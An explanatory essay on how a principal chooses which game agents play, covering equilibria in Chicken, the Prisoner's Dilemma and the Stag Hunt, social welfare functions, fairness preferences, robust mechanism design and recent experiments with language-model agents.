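# Choosing the game that agents will play: how a principal can favour one player, the group or itself

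## What it means to choose a game for others

In game theory, a game is a situation in which several agents each choose an action, and each agent's result depends on what all of them chose. Often someone, called the *principal*, decides beforehand which game the agents will play. For example, an online marketplace sets the bidding rules for its traders, and a company that deploys an AI system decides what the system may do and what it should aim for. The principal does not play the game but cares about its outcome.

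*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) opens with an example in which a principal with some stake in the result must decide whether Alice and Bob will play Chicken or each receive a sure 5. (The sure 5 is also a game, a trivial one in which nobody has anything to decide.) In Chicken, each player wants their own way, and both do badly if neither gives in. Whether the principal should prefer Chicken depends on how Alice and Bob would play it, which the rules don't determine.

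### Two games and their equilibria

A game in *normal form* consists of a set of players, a set of *actions* for each player, and a rule that gives each player a number, called a *payoff*, for every *outcome*. An outcome is a combination of one action per player. The players choose once, simultaneously. A payoff reflects everything the player cares about in that outcome, so if Alice cares about fairness, her payoffs already include it. Comparing different games also requires the assumption, which Oesterheld and Conitzer state explicitly, that a 5 for Alice in one game is worth as much to her as a 5 in any other.

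Here is Chicken, with Alice's payoff first in each cell.

| | Bob yields | Bob insists |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice yields** | 6, 6 | 3, 9 |
| **Alice insists** | 9, 3 | 0, 0 |

A *Nash equilibrium* is an outcome from which no player gains by changing only her own action. Alice insisting while Bob yields is an equilibrium, because Alice would drop from 9 to 6 by yielding and Bob would drop from 3 to 0 by insisting. Bob insisting while Alice yields is an equilibrium for the same reason. Both yielding is not an equilibrium, because either player could switch to insisting and get 9 instead of 6. Both insisting is not one either, because either player could switch to yielding and get 3 instead of 0.

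Both of these equilibria are *pure*, meaning each player picks one action for certain. An equilibrium in which players randomise is *mixed*. To find the one in Chicken, suppose Bob insists with probability *q*. Alice then gets 9(1 − *q*) on average from insisting and 6(1 − *q*) + 3*q* from yielding. She has no reason to randomise unless these are equal, which happens at *q* = 1/2. The game is symmetric, so in the mixed equilibrium each player insists half the time. All four outcomes are then equally likely, including the one where both get nothing, and each player's expected payoff is (6 + 3 + 9 + 0)/4 = 4.5.

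So Chicken has three equilibria, and the principal can set them beside the sure 5.

| What happens | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken: Alice insists, Bob yields | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Chicken: Bob insists, Alice yields | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Chicken: each insists half the time (average) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9 |
| The sure 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

A principal who is Alice's friend should choose Chicken if she expects Alice to get her way, and the sure 5 if she expects either of the other equilibria. A principal who wants the largest total should choose Chicken if she expects exactly one player to give in, and the sure 5 if she expects both to randomise. The matrix doesn't give the probability of each equilibrium, but suppose Alice's friend thinks that Alice will get her way with probability *p* and that otherwise Bob will get his. Chicken is then worth 3 + 6*p* to Alice, which is more than 5 when *p*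 is above one third.

One could reply that two players in identical positions should behave identically, which would single out the mixed equilibrium and settle the matter in favour of the sure 5. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, consider this reply for a similar game but give it little weight, because they chose a symmetric game only for simplicity and most games are not symmetric. They grant that some games have one equilibrium that stands out and that everyone expects, but maintain that in many games it is unclear which equilibrium the players should choose. In the 2025 paper they go further and call equilibrium selection "an unsolved and probably unsolvable problem".

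A principal can't avoid the question here by asking only for a change that hurts nobody. An outcome is a *Pareto improvement* on another if no player is worse off in it, and a *strict* one if at least one player is also better off. The sure 5 is a strict Pareto improvement on the average result of the mixed equilibrium, but compared with either pure equilibrium, it helps one player and hurts the other.

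Not every game is this awkward. In the Prisoner's Dilemma each player can cooperate or defect:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Alice defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Bob cooperates, Alice gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If he defects, she gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. One action *strictly dominates* another when it does better whatever the other players do, and defecting strictly dominates cooperating for both players. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, even if players can randomise, because a player who sometimes cooperates would do better by always defecting. Mutual cooperation would be a strict Pareto improvement on it. A principal who had to choose between this game and a sure 2 for each player could take the sure 2 with some confidence. The prediction also seems to hold for current AI agents.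 In *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), six language models played one-shot dilemmas of this kind and defected throughout.

Dominance can also rule out actions in rounds. *CoopEval* includes a trust game in which one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns. Investing is the better choice if the other player shares, so at first the investor cannot rule out either action. For the other player, however, keeping the returns strictly dominates sharing them. Once the investor rules out sharing, not investing strictly dominates investing. Game theorists call this *iterated elimination* of dominated actions. But dominance often rules out nothing, as Tewolde and colleagues point out. In Chicken, for example, no action can be eliminated even in the first round, because each player does better by insisting if the other yields and by yielding if the other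 insists.

The difference matters even when the players are the principal and can sign any agreement they like. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they can agree to cooperate, since both can see that they would each get 3 instead of 1. In Chicken they might agree to toss a coin over who insists, which is worth 6 to each. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, explain that this can fail if Alice and Bob each expect to insist while the other yields, because each then expects 9 without the agreement and neither will sign. Asking them what they expect may not help, since each has a reason to claim that they were going to insist anyway.

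### What the principal can do, and when

The principal chooses a game, and the agents learn which game it is. The agents then choose their actions, and an outcome follows. The principal judges that outcome by its own ranking, which may match one agent's preferences, those of the group as a whole, or neither. The ranking may also be incomplete. For example, a committee that prefers one outcome to another only when every member agrees will leave many pairs of outcomes unranked.

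The principal differs from case to case. In his Nobel lecture, *Mechanism Design*, Maskin (2007) notes that a seller usually picks the auction format and the framers of a constitution pick the voting rule. A home buyer and a builder negotiate their contract themselves, so the players are also the principal.

According to Maskin, a principal chooses a game instead of ordering the outcome it wants because it lacks information that the players have. An auctioneer who knew which bidder valued a painting most could give it to that bidder. The bidders know this but the auctioneer doesn't, so the auctioneer needs rules that reveal it. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) add a reason that has more to do with skill. A player who delegates a decision to an expert representative trusts the representative's judgement more than her own, and would lose the benefit of that judgement by dictating the move.

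The principal's powers determine which games it can choose among. A principal with the least power picks from a fixed list, as with Chicken and the sure 5. A platform where language models act for human users does this when it adopts a procedure for matching people to places, such as students to schools. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) examines whether the standard procedures still work as intended when models make the decisions. A principal that can also change how a game is presented can have more options. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) studies agents from four model families in settings that include a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. It varies the format in which agents meet the auction and the text that explains it, on the grounds that both affect agents' decisions.

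A principal may also be able to remove actions. If it takes insisting away from both players in Chicken, 6 each is all that remains; if it takes insisting away from Bob alone, Alice will insist and collect 9. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) have an example with two robots that share a resource. Robot 1 gains by stealing from the resource whatever Robot 2 does, so Robot 2 guards it closely, which slows both of them down. If Robot 1's owner visibly forbids theft, Robot 2 does better by giving free access. (In the full example the owner also changes how her robot scores the remaining outcomes, so she is using two powers at once.)

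Payments and penalties change what actions are worth to the players but not which actions are available. A fine of 4 for insisting would make yielding strictly dominant in Chicken. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) studies a marketplace that lowers the reputation of language-model sellers for dishonesty. The platform cannot see who was honest and must rely on noisy, biased complaints. It also cannot count on the sellers to respond to a penalty as rational players would, because their behaviour shifts with the wording of their prompts.

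With AI agents, the principal can often go further and set the agents' goals. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, try to make a model respond to a threat to burn $100 exactly as it would to a threat to spend $100 on advertisements attacking its user. Someone who wants to extort the user can then threaten to burn the money instead, and if the threat fails and he carries it out, the user loses nothing.

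Finally, the principal can offer the agents a binding agreement that they are free to decline. One form is a mediator, a third party that plays on behalf of everyone who signs up, following a plan that all the players know in advance. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the plan might be to cooperate if both players have signed and to defect if only one has. It is then an equilibrium for both to sign, because a player who stays out and defects gets 1 when the mediator defects for the other player, instead of the 3 they would get by signing. *CoopEval* tested mediators, contracts under which players pay each other depending on what they do, and two arrangements based on repeated play. Mediators and contracts were the most effective at getting capable models to cooperate, although every agent could still act as it would have in the original game.

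These powers overlap. A contract that moves money between players is both an agreement and a payment, and a fine large enough to rule out an action is hard to distinguish from a ban. The principal's choice depends on the set of games these powers make available.

### Where the question comes from

Economists have studied the principal's problem for more than sixty years under the name *mechanism design*. Maskin describes it as the engineering side of economic theory, in which economists start with the outcome somebody wants and ask whether any institution would bring it about. Leonid Hurwicz formalized it in 1960 by defining a mechanism as a game in which participants send messages and a fixed rule assigns an outcome to every combination of messages. In 1972 he added *incentive compatibility*, roughly the requirement that participants have no reason to misreport what they know.

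Multiple equilibria were a problem in this work as well. The Nobel Prize's *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* (2007) gives the example of double auctions, where buyers and sellers both name prices. These tend to have many equilibria, including some in which hardly anyone trades. In 1977 Maskin gave the first general solution to the problem of designing a mechanism whose equilibria are all good. His solution works for a principal who can build any mechanism and whose goal satisfies the theory's conditions. It is less useful to a principal who must soon choose one of three existing games, each with several equilibria. The designers that economists study need not be benevolent either. According to the same Nobel account, whoever has the power to select an institution may well select it in their own interest, and the theory covers this case too.

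The participants in all this were people or firms. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), which surveys sixty years of the field, now includes mechanisms for algorithms and language models among the main lines of development since 2006.

The more recent approach to the choice between games grew out of delegation. Oesterheld and Conitzer presented their paper on delegated play at a conference in May 2021 and published the journal version in October 2022. In their setting, the players are jointly the principal, and each has a representative who plays for her. The players look for instructions that leave each of them at least as well off as before, however the representatives would have played the original game. Oesterheld and Conitzer called such a change a *safe Pareto improvement*. The November 2025 paper extended this to any principal, any preferences over outcomes, any set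 of games to choose from, and any assumptions about how play in one game relates to play in another.

A principal first has to decide whose preferences count, because Alice's friend and Bob's friend will judge the table of equilibria differently. It can then try to predict how the agents will play each game. Where it has no prediction it trusts, it can look for pairs of games whose outcomes correspond closely enough to compare without one, though working out everything that follows from these pairings raises computational difficulties. If none of the available games is good enough, the principal may be able to improve one by paying the agents or giving them different goals. The choice also has to be binding, because an agent that can return to the old game will do so whenever it benefits. If the agents are AI systems, the principal can run them through the game many times beforehand to see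 whether they play as the theory assumes, which the framers of a constitution could not do with citizens.

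## Deciding whose preferences the choice should serve

Even a principal who knew exactly how every game would end would have to decide which outcome it wanted. Oesterheld and Conitzer name three possible aims: serving the interests of one player, the preferences of the players as a group, or the principal's own interests. These aims can conflict. Suppose the principal can choose among three games, each with a single certain outcome, and that it also gets something from the outcome.

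| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Game A** | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| **Game B** | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| **Game C** | 2 | 3 | 5 |

A principal that favours Player 1 picks A, and one that favours Player 2 picks B. A principal that cares only about itself picks C, which gives the two players their lowest combined payoff.

A principal that wants to serve the group needs a way to combine the two players' payoffs. In *Position*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) list three standard formulas for this, called *social welfare functions*. The utilitarian function adds the payoffs. Nash welfare multiplies them and takes the *n*th root, where *n* is the number of players. The egalitarian function counts only the payoff of the player who does worst.

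| | Sum | Nash welfare | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Game A** | 7 | 2.4 | 1 |
| **Game B** | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| **Game C** | 5 | 2.4 | 2 |

B is best by all three measures. If B is unavailable, A is best by the sum, C is best by the minimum, and the two tie on Nash welfare.

The Pareto ordering, which counts only strict Pareto improvements, ranks B above C. It doesn't rank A against C, nor does it rank A against B, because Player 1 prefers A and Player 2 prefers B. A principal that acts only on Pareto improvements can therefore reject C whenever B is available but has no basis for choosing between A and B.

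### What each ordering assumes

The Pareto ordering needs the least information, only that each player's payoffs are comparable across games. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that only the order of those payoffs matters. It makes no difference how much Player 1 prefers her 4 in game B to her 2 in game C, or how that 4 compares with Player 2's payoff.

Each welfare function requires a different kind of comparison between players. Multiplying all of Player 1's payoffs by three doesn't change her preferences, but it changes the sums to 19, 16 and 9, so the utilitarian principal switches to A. The Nash welfare ranking stays the same because all three products grow by the same factor. But that ranking depends on where each player's zero is. If we add 10 to all of Player 2's payoffs, the products become 66, 56 and 26, and A ranks first.

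| | Sum picks | Nash welfare picks | Minimum picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Payoffs as given** | B | B | B |
| **Player 1's payoffs times 3** | A | B | B |
| **Player 2's payoffs plus 10** | B | A | A |

A utilitarian principal has to justify its unit of measurement, and one that uses Nash welfare has to justify its zero point, which might be what each player would have if no game took place. An egalitarian principal has to be able to tell which player is worse off.

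Money offers a common unit, but many people would deny that an extra euro matters as much to a rich person as to a poor one. In *LLM Economist* (2025), a language model sets income taxes for a simulated population of workers. This tax planner divides each worker's utility by the worker's pre-tax income before adding up the results, so a given gain in utility counts five times as much for someone who earns 20,000 as for someone who earns 100,000. This weighting is an ethical choice, and the workers may well disagree about it.

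### Voting on the goal

If the players disagree about the goal, the principal can let them vote on it. Zhang and colleagues propose a framework for this called Social Environment Design. The players first report their preferences over a list of welfare functions, and a voting rule turns the reports into a goal for the principal. The principal then sets the rules of an economy to serve that goal. The players act in their own interests under those rules for a while, then vote again, and the economy continues from its current state. The voting rule may also give weight to the principal's own preferences, or even count only those, as when an auctioneer just wants revenue.

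In their example, agents pick apples. Once the agents have picked every apple in an area, none grow back there, so agents who grab what they can may ruin the orchard. The principal taxes apples in three brackets and shares the proceeds equally. Each agent cares partly about its own apples after tax and partly about those of the agents it can see, in proportions that depend on its selfishness, a number between 0 and 1. The principal maximises *η* × (total apples) + (1 − *η*) × (apples of the poorest agent), where *η* is the average selfishness in the group. The more selfish the group, the more weight the principal gives to total output relative to the poorest agent's apples.

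Zhang and colleagues published the code but no experimental results, because they meant the paper as a research agenda. They also left open whether players would vote honestly, and there is reason to doubt it. If the principal asked agents how selfish they were and averaged the answers, an agent who wanted more weight on output could claim to be completely selfish.

Another difficulty is that players who can tell which game each goal would select have no reason to vote on the goals' merits. In the version of the example where Player 1's payoffs are three times as large, she should vote to maximise the sum of payoffs whatever she thinks of utilitarianism, because that goal selects game A, which she prefers. In earlier work by Koster and colleagues, people chose between the mechanisms themselves by majority vote. Zhang and colleagues suggest that voting on goals instead, with a rule other than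 majority, could protect minorities better. That seems plausible when the players are unsure which goal will favour them, but much less so when they can work it out.

Later work has taken up different parts of the proposal. *Large Legislative Models* (2024) adopts its formal model, in which a policymaker commits to a policy and the other players observe it and respond. *Democracy-in-Silico* (2025) varies the political institutions of a simulated society of AI agents, including whether it elects its legislature by first-past-the-post or proportional representation. But someone must also choose the voting rule, and players who disagree about the goal will probably disagree about the rule too.

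### Players who care about each other's payoffs

Economists use "social preferences" in two senses. The first, used so far, is the group's ranking of outcomes. The second is an individual's concern for what other people get. Alice has social preferences in this second sense if she would give up some money so that Bob gets more, or so that he gets less.

In principle, a player's payoffs already include such concerns, but a principal usually knows only the money, points or goods that each player will receive. It then has to work out how the players feel about the whole distribution.

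The best-known model is due to Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*. For two players who receive *x*₁ and *x*₂, Player 1's utility is

*U*₁ = *x*₁ − *α* · max(*x*₂ − *x*₁, 0) − *β* · max(*x*₁ − *x*₂, 0).

Here *α* measures how much she dislikes being behind and *β* how much she dislikes being ahead. The model assumes that *α* is at least as large as *β*, and that *β* is at least 0 and less than 1. A selfish player has *α* = *β* = 0.

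Now take the Prisoner's Dilemma and read its payoffs as money. If Bob cooperates, Alice gets 3 by cooperating, with no inequality. If she defects she gets 5 and Bob gets 0, which is worth 5 − 5*β* to her. Cooperating is therefore her best reply when 3 > 5 − 5*β*, that is, when *β* is above 0.4. With *α* = *β* = 0.6 for both players, the game becomes:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
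| **Alice cooperates** | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |
| **Alice defects** | 2, −3 | 1, 1 |

Mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium. Mutual defection, previously the only equilibrium, remains one because a player who cooperates alone gets nothing and also resents being behind. There is also a mixed equilibrium in which each player cooperates four times out of five. The principal can no longer confidently prefer a sure 2 for each player, because 2 lies between the 3 from mutual cooperation and the 1 from mutual defection.

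Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, pooled 289 estimates from 40 articles and found an average of 0.467 for *α* and 0.331 for *β*. Someone with the average *β* would defect in this Prisoner's Dilemma, but is only a little below the 0.4 threshold. If defecting against a cooperator paid 4 instead of 5, the threshold would fall to 0.25 and the same person would cooperate with a cooperator. But in an earlier version of the analysis, Nunnari reports that estimates differ widely between individuals and between studies, and change with the experimental task. Fehr and Charness (2025), in *Social Preferences*, conclude from the wider literature that a large majority of people have social preferences of some kind.

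The evidence on language models is less consistent. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) estimates the two parameters from the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. A responder who accepts 3 out of 10 but nothing lower has an *α* of roughly 0.75, because at that value her dislike of being 4 behind exactly cancels the 3 she gains. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025), GPT accepted offers as low as $1 in all 100 runs, which suggests a small *α*. Yet when GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen could divide money however they liked, they gave away more than human subjects did, which suggests a substantial *β*. If both readings are right, GPT violates the model's assumption that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead. The models also differed from one another, and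 the newer ones that Tewolde and colleagues tested always defected in one-shot dilemmas. I don't think a principal should apply an estimate of *β* from humans, or from last year's models, to current ones.

Such preferences can also change what the principal should choose. If the payoffs in games A, B and C are money, then A is worth 6 − 5*β* to Player 1 and B is worth 4, so she prefers B when *β* is above the same threshold of 0.4. Player 2 prefers B anyway, so B now ranks above A in the Pareto ordering, which previously ranked neither above the other.

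A group-minded principal also has to decide whether to count these feelings at all. The total payoff in money is 7 in A and 5 in C. With Nunnari and Pozzi's average values for both players, total utility is 3.0 in A and 4.2 in C, mostly because Player 2 so dislikes being far behind in A. Someone who thinks envy deserves no weight in public decisions will therefore rank A above C, while a utilitarian who accepts people's preferences as they are will rank C above A. The formula describes only what the players feel, so it can't settle which ranking to use.

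### Rules that work for unselfish players

A principal that designs a game for selfish players can get a worse result than it expected if the players care about each other. Bierbrauer, Ockenfels and colleagues study this in two classic problems in *Robust mechanism design and social preferences* (2017), and their 2016 working paper of the same title describes the experiments in detail.

In the first problem, a buyer and a seller trade some quantity of a good. The buyer's valuation can be high or low, and so can the seller's cost. The principal wants to maximise the seller's profit but knows neither the valuation nor the cost. It asks both players to report what they know, and a fixed rule sets the quantity and price from their reports.

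If everyone is selfish, the best rule for the seller makes a high-valuation buyer indifferent between telling the truth and pretending to have a low valuation, because any gain from honesty would be money that the seller could have had. For the experiment, Bierbrauer and colleagues made honesty worth an extra two cents. With a low-cost seller, an honest buyer got 3.99 and the seller 6.65, while a buyer who understated his valuation got 3.97 and the seller 5.52. Lying therefore cost the buyer 0.02 and reduced the seller's lead from 2.66 to 1.55. In the Fehr–Schmidt model this is worth doing for any *α* above about 0.02, so even a buyer with very slight concerns about fairness should lie.

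Rival models explain the buyers' behaviour differently. In some, for instance, the buyer wants to punish the seller for being unkind. But in nearly all of them, people who can't affect anyone else's payoff maximise their own. Since people also differ from one another, Bierbrauer and colleagues rely on this shared feature instead of estimating the buyers' *α* and adjusting the rule. They look for *externality-free* rules, under which a person who reports honestly gets the same payoff whatever the other person reports. Under their rule, an honest low-cost seller gets 5.33 whether or not the buyer understates, so the buyer can no longer hurt her and loses two cents by trying.

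They tested the rules on students in Cologne, who knew each other's valuations and costs. Under the rule designed for selfish players, 8 of 63 high-valuation buyers understated their valuation when facing a low-cost seller, and 10 of 63 did when facing a high-cost one. Under the externality-free rule, the figures were 1 of 64 and 2 of 64. Almost everyone else was honest under both rules.

Still, the seller's average profit was slightly lower under the externality-free rule, at 4.77 against 4.82, though the difference was not statistically significant. Under this rule, the seller gives up some profit from every honest buyer to stop a few dishonest ones, which would have been worthwhile only if more than a third of the high-valuation buyers had lied without it. A third rule earned the seller more than either, at 4.90. It protected only the seller's payoff from the buyer's report, because that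 was where people had deviated. To design such a rule, the principal needs to have watched people play so that it knows which deviations to guard against.

In the second problem, the principal wants to maximise the sum of two people's utilities. One person is more skilled than the other, and the principal must set taxes without knowing which. A scheme by Thomas Piketty, in which each person's tax depends on both people's reports, yields a total of 7.06 if both are honest. A conventional income tax in the tradition of James Mirrlees, in which each person's tax depends only on their own actions, yields 6.98. But under Piketty's scheme the skilled person can cut the other's utility from 3.98 to 2.32 by understating her skill, and loses only 0.02 herself. In the experiment, 21 of 126 skilled participants did this, against 4 of 126 under the conventional tax. The average total was 6.78 for Piketty's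 scheme and 6.93 for the conventional one. About as many people deviated as in the trading problem, but here deviations by 5% were enough to reverse the ranking, because each one did much more damage.

The same problem arises in second-price auctions, where a bidder who expects to lose can still raise the price the winner pays. *An Externality-Robust Auction* cites laboratory evidence that some bidders have such spiteful motives, and derives and tests an auction format robust to them.

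### When a selfish player picks the game

A principal who is also one of the players will not necessarily serve the others badly, but good intentions may not be enough to serve them well. In *Experimental Social Planners*, Engel and Hippel (2017) gave one participant the power to impose a scheme of contributions to a public good on a group. They describe these planners in their subtitle as "Good Natured, but Overly Optimistic".

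Selfish choosers sometimes help the other player by accident. In *A dynamic over games drives selfish agents to win–win outcomes*, Frey and Atkisson (2020) simulated two players moving through a set of 144 games. In each game, both players have two actions and rank the four possible outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). The players start in a random game and play an equilibrium of it, and whoever does better chooses every later game. At each step, the chooser can move only to a neighbouring game, which is the current game with two adjacent ranks of one player swapped. She wants a game whose only equilibrium is in pure strategies and gives her a 4, and she doesn't care what the other player gets. She stops when no neighbouring game is better.

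The process can stop in 54 of the 144 games. In half of these (27), both players have the same favourite outcome. Frey and Atkisson call such games win–win. Win–win games make up only a quarter (36) of the full set.

A short count explains the increase. The chooser's favourite outcome is an equilibrium only if the other player does not want to deviate from it. If it is also the other player's favourite, he never wants to deviate. If it is his second favourite, he keeps to it in two cases out of three, if it is his third favourite, in one out of three, and if it is his least favourite, in none. Shared favourites thus account for 1 out of 1 + 2/3 + 1/3, or one half. (Requiring a single equilibrium removes equal numbers of games from both halves.) A selfish chooser who wants a stable result therefore has to give the other player some reason to go along with it.

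This protection is fairly weak. In the other 27 games, only the chooser gets her favourite outcome. The effect also fades quickly as the group grows. With three players, one game in 64 is win–win, and with six, fewer than one in a billion are. Frey and Atkisson find that the chosen games soon become hardly more equal than games drawn at random. Win–win games also become rarer when each player has more actions. Because the model uses ranks, it treats a player who narrowly misses his favourite outcome the same as one who loses heavily.

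Frey and Atkisson argue that their agents are artificially hostile to cooperation, so more realistic agents should do at least as well. This holds for agents with some goodwill, but not for spiteful ones. In their 2019 preprint, some agents choose among games that serve them equally well by preferring the one that puts them furthest ahead, and none of the games where they stop is win–win. When agents instead prefer the game with the largest total payoff, they stop only at win–win games.

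The simulated choosers also have an easier task than most principals. Chicken has two pure equilibria, so a chooser who reaches it moves on to a game with only one. If a principal must pick from a short list, every game on it may have several pure equilibria.

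## Comparing games by their predicted, best or worst equilibrium

A principal that knows how it ranks outcomes usually compares two games by listing the equilibria of each, selecting one per game, and choosing the game whose selected equilibrium ranks higher. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) describes this as common practice in several fields, which differ in how they select the equilibrium. The principal can assume that the agents will play the equilibrium it likes best or the one it likes least, or it can try to predict which one they will play.

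### Assuming the best

A principal that assumes agents will play the equilibrium it likes best only needs a game to have one good equilibrium. Economists say that a game *weakly implements* a goal if, whatever the agents' preferences are, at least one equilibrium leads to an outcome that meets the goal. In much of mechanism design, the designer builds a game in which it is an equilibrium for everyone to be honest, then assumes that everyone will be, even if the game has other equilibria.

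If the goal is a high total payoff, the *price of stability* measures how far the best equilibrium falls short of the best outcome. It is the highest total payoff in the game divided by the total in the best equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the highest total is 6, from mutual cooperation, and the only equilibrium gives 2, so the price of stability is 3. In Chicken it is 1, because the two pure equilibria reach the highest total of 12.

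Assuming the best equilibrium is reasonable when the principal can tell the agents which equilibrium to play. No agent gains by being the only one to deviate from an equilibrium, so each has a reason to follow the recommendation if she expects the others to. A traffic light acts roughly like such a recommendation. *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) describes drivers who meet at an intersection, where one should go and the other should stop. If nothing distinguishes the two drivers, the only stable pattern is for half of all drivers to go and half to stop, so half of all meetings end badly. If a light is green for one driver and red for the other, a pattern is stable only if drivers use the light, although they could just as well settle on going at red.

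A coin toss could do the same for Chicken, but the players disagree about who should yield. If Bob loses the toss but thinks Alice might yield anyway, he may refuse to give way.

The principal can usually tell when the assumption fails. The agents either play another equilibrium, as in the double auctions where hardly anyone trades, or fail to reach an equilibrium.

### Assuming the worst

A game *fully implements* a goal if it has at least one equilibrium and every equilibrium leads to an outcome that meets the goal. The principal then doesn't need to care which equilibrium the agents play. Maskin's 1977 result, mentioned earlier, describes which goals can be fully implemented, and its central condition is *monotonicity*.

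If a monotonic goal selects an outcome, it must still select that outcome after the agents' preferences change, as long as no agent comes to prefer an alternative to it that she didn't prefer before.

Full implementation requires this because an equilibrium that leads to the selected outcome remains an equilibrium after the preferences change. In the original equilibrium, an agent who deviates alone can only reach outcomes that she likes no better than the selected one. She still likes none of them better after the change, so she still has no reason to deviate. Full implementation requires every equilibrium outcome to satisfy the goal, so the selected outcome must satisfy it under the new preferences too.

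The judgement of Solomon is a standard example of a goal that fails the test. Two women, here Anna and Beth, each claim to be a child's mother, and the king wants to give the child to the real mother. She would rather give the child up than see it killed, while the other woman would rather see it killed than let her rival have it.

| | Anna's ranking, best first | Beth's ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
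| **Anna is the mother** | Anna gets the child; Beth gets the child; the child dies | Beth gets the child; the child dies; Anna gets the child |
| **Beth is the mother** | Anna gets the child; the child dies; Beth gets the child | Beth gets the child; Anna gets the child; the child dies |

In the first row, the king wants Anna to get the child. In the second row, Anna still ranks that outcome first, and Beth now ranks it second instead of last. The outcome hasn't fallen in either woman's ranking, so monotonicity requires the king to give Anna the child here too, although Beth is the mother. Any game with an equilibrium in which Anna gets the child when she is the mother therefore also has an equilibrium in which she gets the child when Beth is the mother.

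Maskin also showed that monotonicity is sufficient when there are three or more agents and the goal satisfies *no veto power*. This condition requires the goal to select any outcome that all agents, or all but one, rank first.

The worst-case counterpart to the price of stability is the *price of anarchy*, the highest total in the game divided by the total in the worst equilibrium. In Chicken it is 12/9, or 4/3. As Sauerberg and Oesterheld explain, such ratios measure how much the group would gain from some additional power, in this case central control over everyone's actions. They compare each game only with its own best outcome, so a principal choosing between games should compare the totals themselves. For example, the sure 5 has a price of anarchy of 1, but so would a sure 1.

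Assuming the worst makes sense when a bad equilibrium would be disastrous, or when the agents have an interest in finding one, like bidders who would all benefit from keeping prices low. But removing every bad equilibrium can require more of the principal than creating a good one. Mistakes are also harder to notice, because a principal that rejects a game over an equilibrium the agents would never have played doesn't get to see how they would have played it.

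### Chicken or a sure 5

The principal's goal determines whether the two assumptions lead to different choices. The last row of the table is for an egalitarian principal, who looks at the lower of the two players' average payoffs.

| Goal | Best equilibrium of Chicken | Worst equilibrium of Chicken | The sure 5 | Choice if assuming the best | Choice if assuming the worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
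| **Alice's payoff** | 9 | 3 | 5 | Chicken | Sure 5 |
| **Total payoff** | 12 | 9 | 10 | Chicken | Sure 5 |
| **Lower payoff** | 4.5 | 3 | 5 | Sure 5 | Sure 5 |

The egalitarian can take the sure 5 without deciding which equilibrium to expect. A principal who cares about the total does have to decide, because the two assumptions lead to different choices when the sure payment is between 4.5 and 6 per player. Above 6, the payment is better under both assumptions, and below 4.5, Chicken is better under both.

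The outcome can also be worse than the worst equilibrium. If Alice and Bob both insist, the total is 0. This happens a quarter of the time in the mixed equilibrium, and always if each player is confident that the other will yield. A more cautious principal could look at the worst outcome that remains after ruling out dominated actions. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention work by Monderer and colleagues that compares mechanisms in roughly this way. Since Chicken has no dominated actions, such a principal would judge it by the total of 0 and prefer even a guaranteed 1 for each player, which seems too cautious for most purposes.

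A principal who cares about the total needs only a rough estimate of how often Alice and Bob will both insist in Chicken. The total is 0 if they both insist and 12 otherwise, so on average it is 12 × (1 − the probability that both insist). This is more than 10 when the probability is below one sixth. The principal doesn't need to know which equilibrium Alice and Bob will play, or whether they will play one at all.

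### Predicting play from the payoffs

The best-known attempt to predict which equilibrium players will choose is a 1988 book by John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten. The Stag Hunt, a game that goes back to a story by Rousseau, illustrates two of their criteria. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they both go after it, but either can catch hares alone.

| | Bob hunts the stag | Bob hunts hares |
|---|---|---|
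| **Alice hunts the stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 6 |
| **Alice hunts hares** | 6, 0 | 6, 6 |

It is an equilibrium for both hunters to hunt the stag, and also for both to hunt hares. One equilibrium *payoff-dominates* another if every player gets more in the first. Here, the stag equilibrium payoff-dominates the hare equilibrium because each hunter gets 9 instead of 6.

*Risk dominance* accounts for the possibility that players are unsure of each other. In a game with two players, two actions each and two pure equilibria, we multiply the amounts that the two players would each lose by deviating alone from a given equilibrium. The equilibrium with the larger product risk-dominates the other. Either hunter would lose 3 by leaving the stag equilibrium, so its product is 9. Either would lose 6 by leaving the hare equilibrium, so its product is 36, and the hare equilibrium is risk-dominant.

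If Alice thinks that Bob will hunt the stag with probability *p*, she expects 9*p* from hunting it herself and 6 from hunting hares, so she should hunt the stag only if *p* is above 2/3. If she has no idea what Bob will do and treats his choice as a coin toss, she should hunt hares.

So a principal choosing between the Stag Hunt and a sure 8 for each player would choose the hunt if it trusted payoff dominance, and the sure 8 if it trusted risk dominance. Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance. Goeree and Holt list further approaches from other researchers: equilibrium models with noise, evolutionary models and two kinds of learning model.

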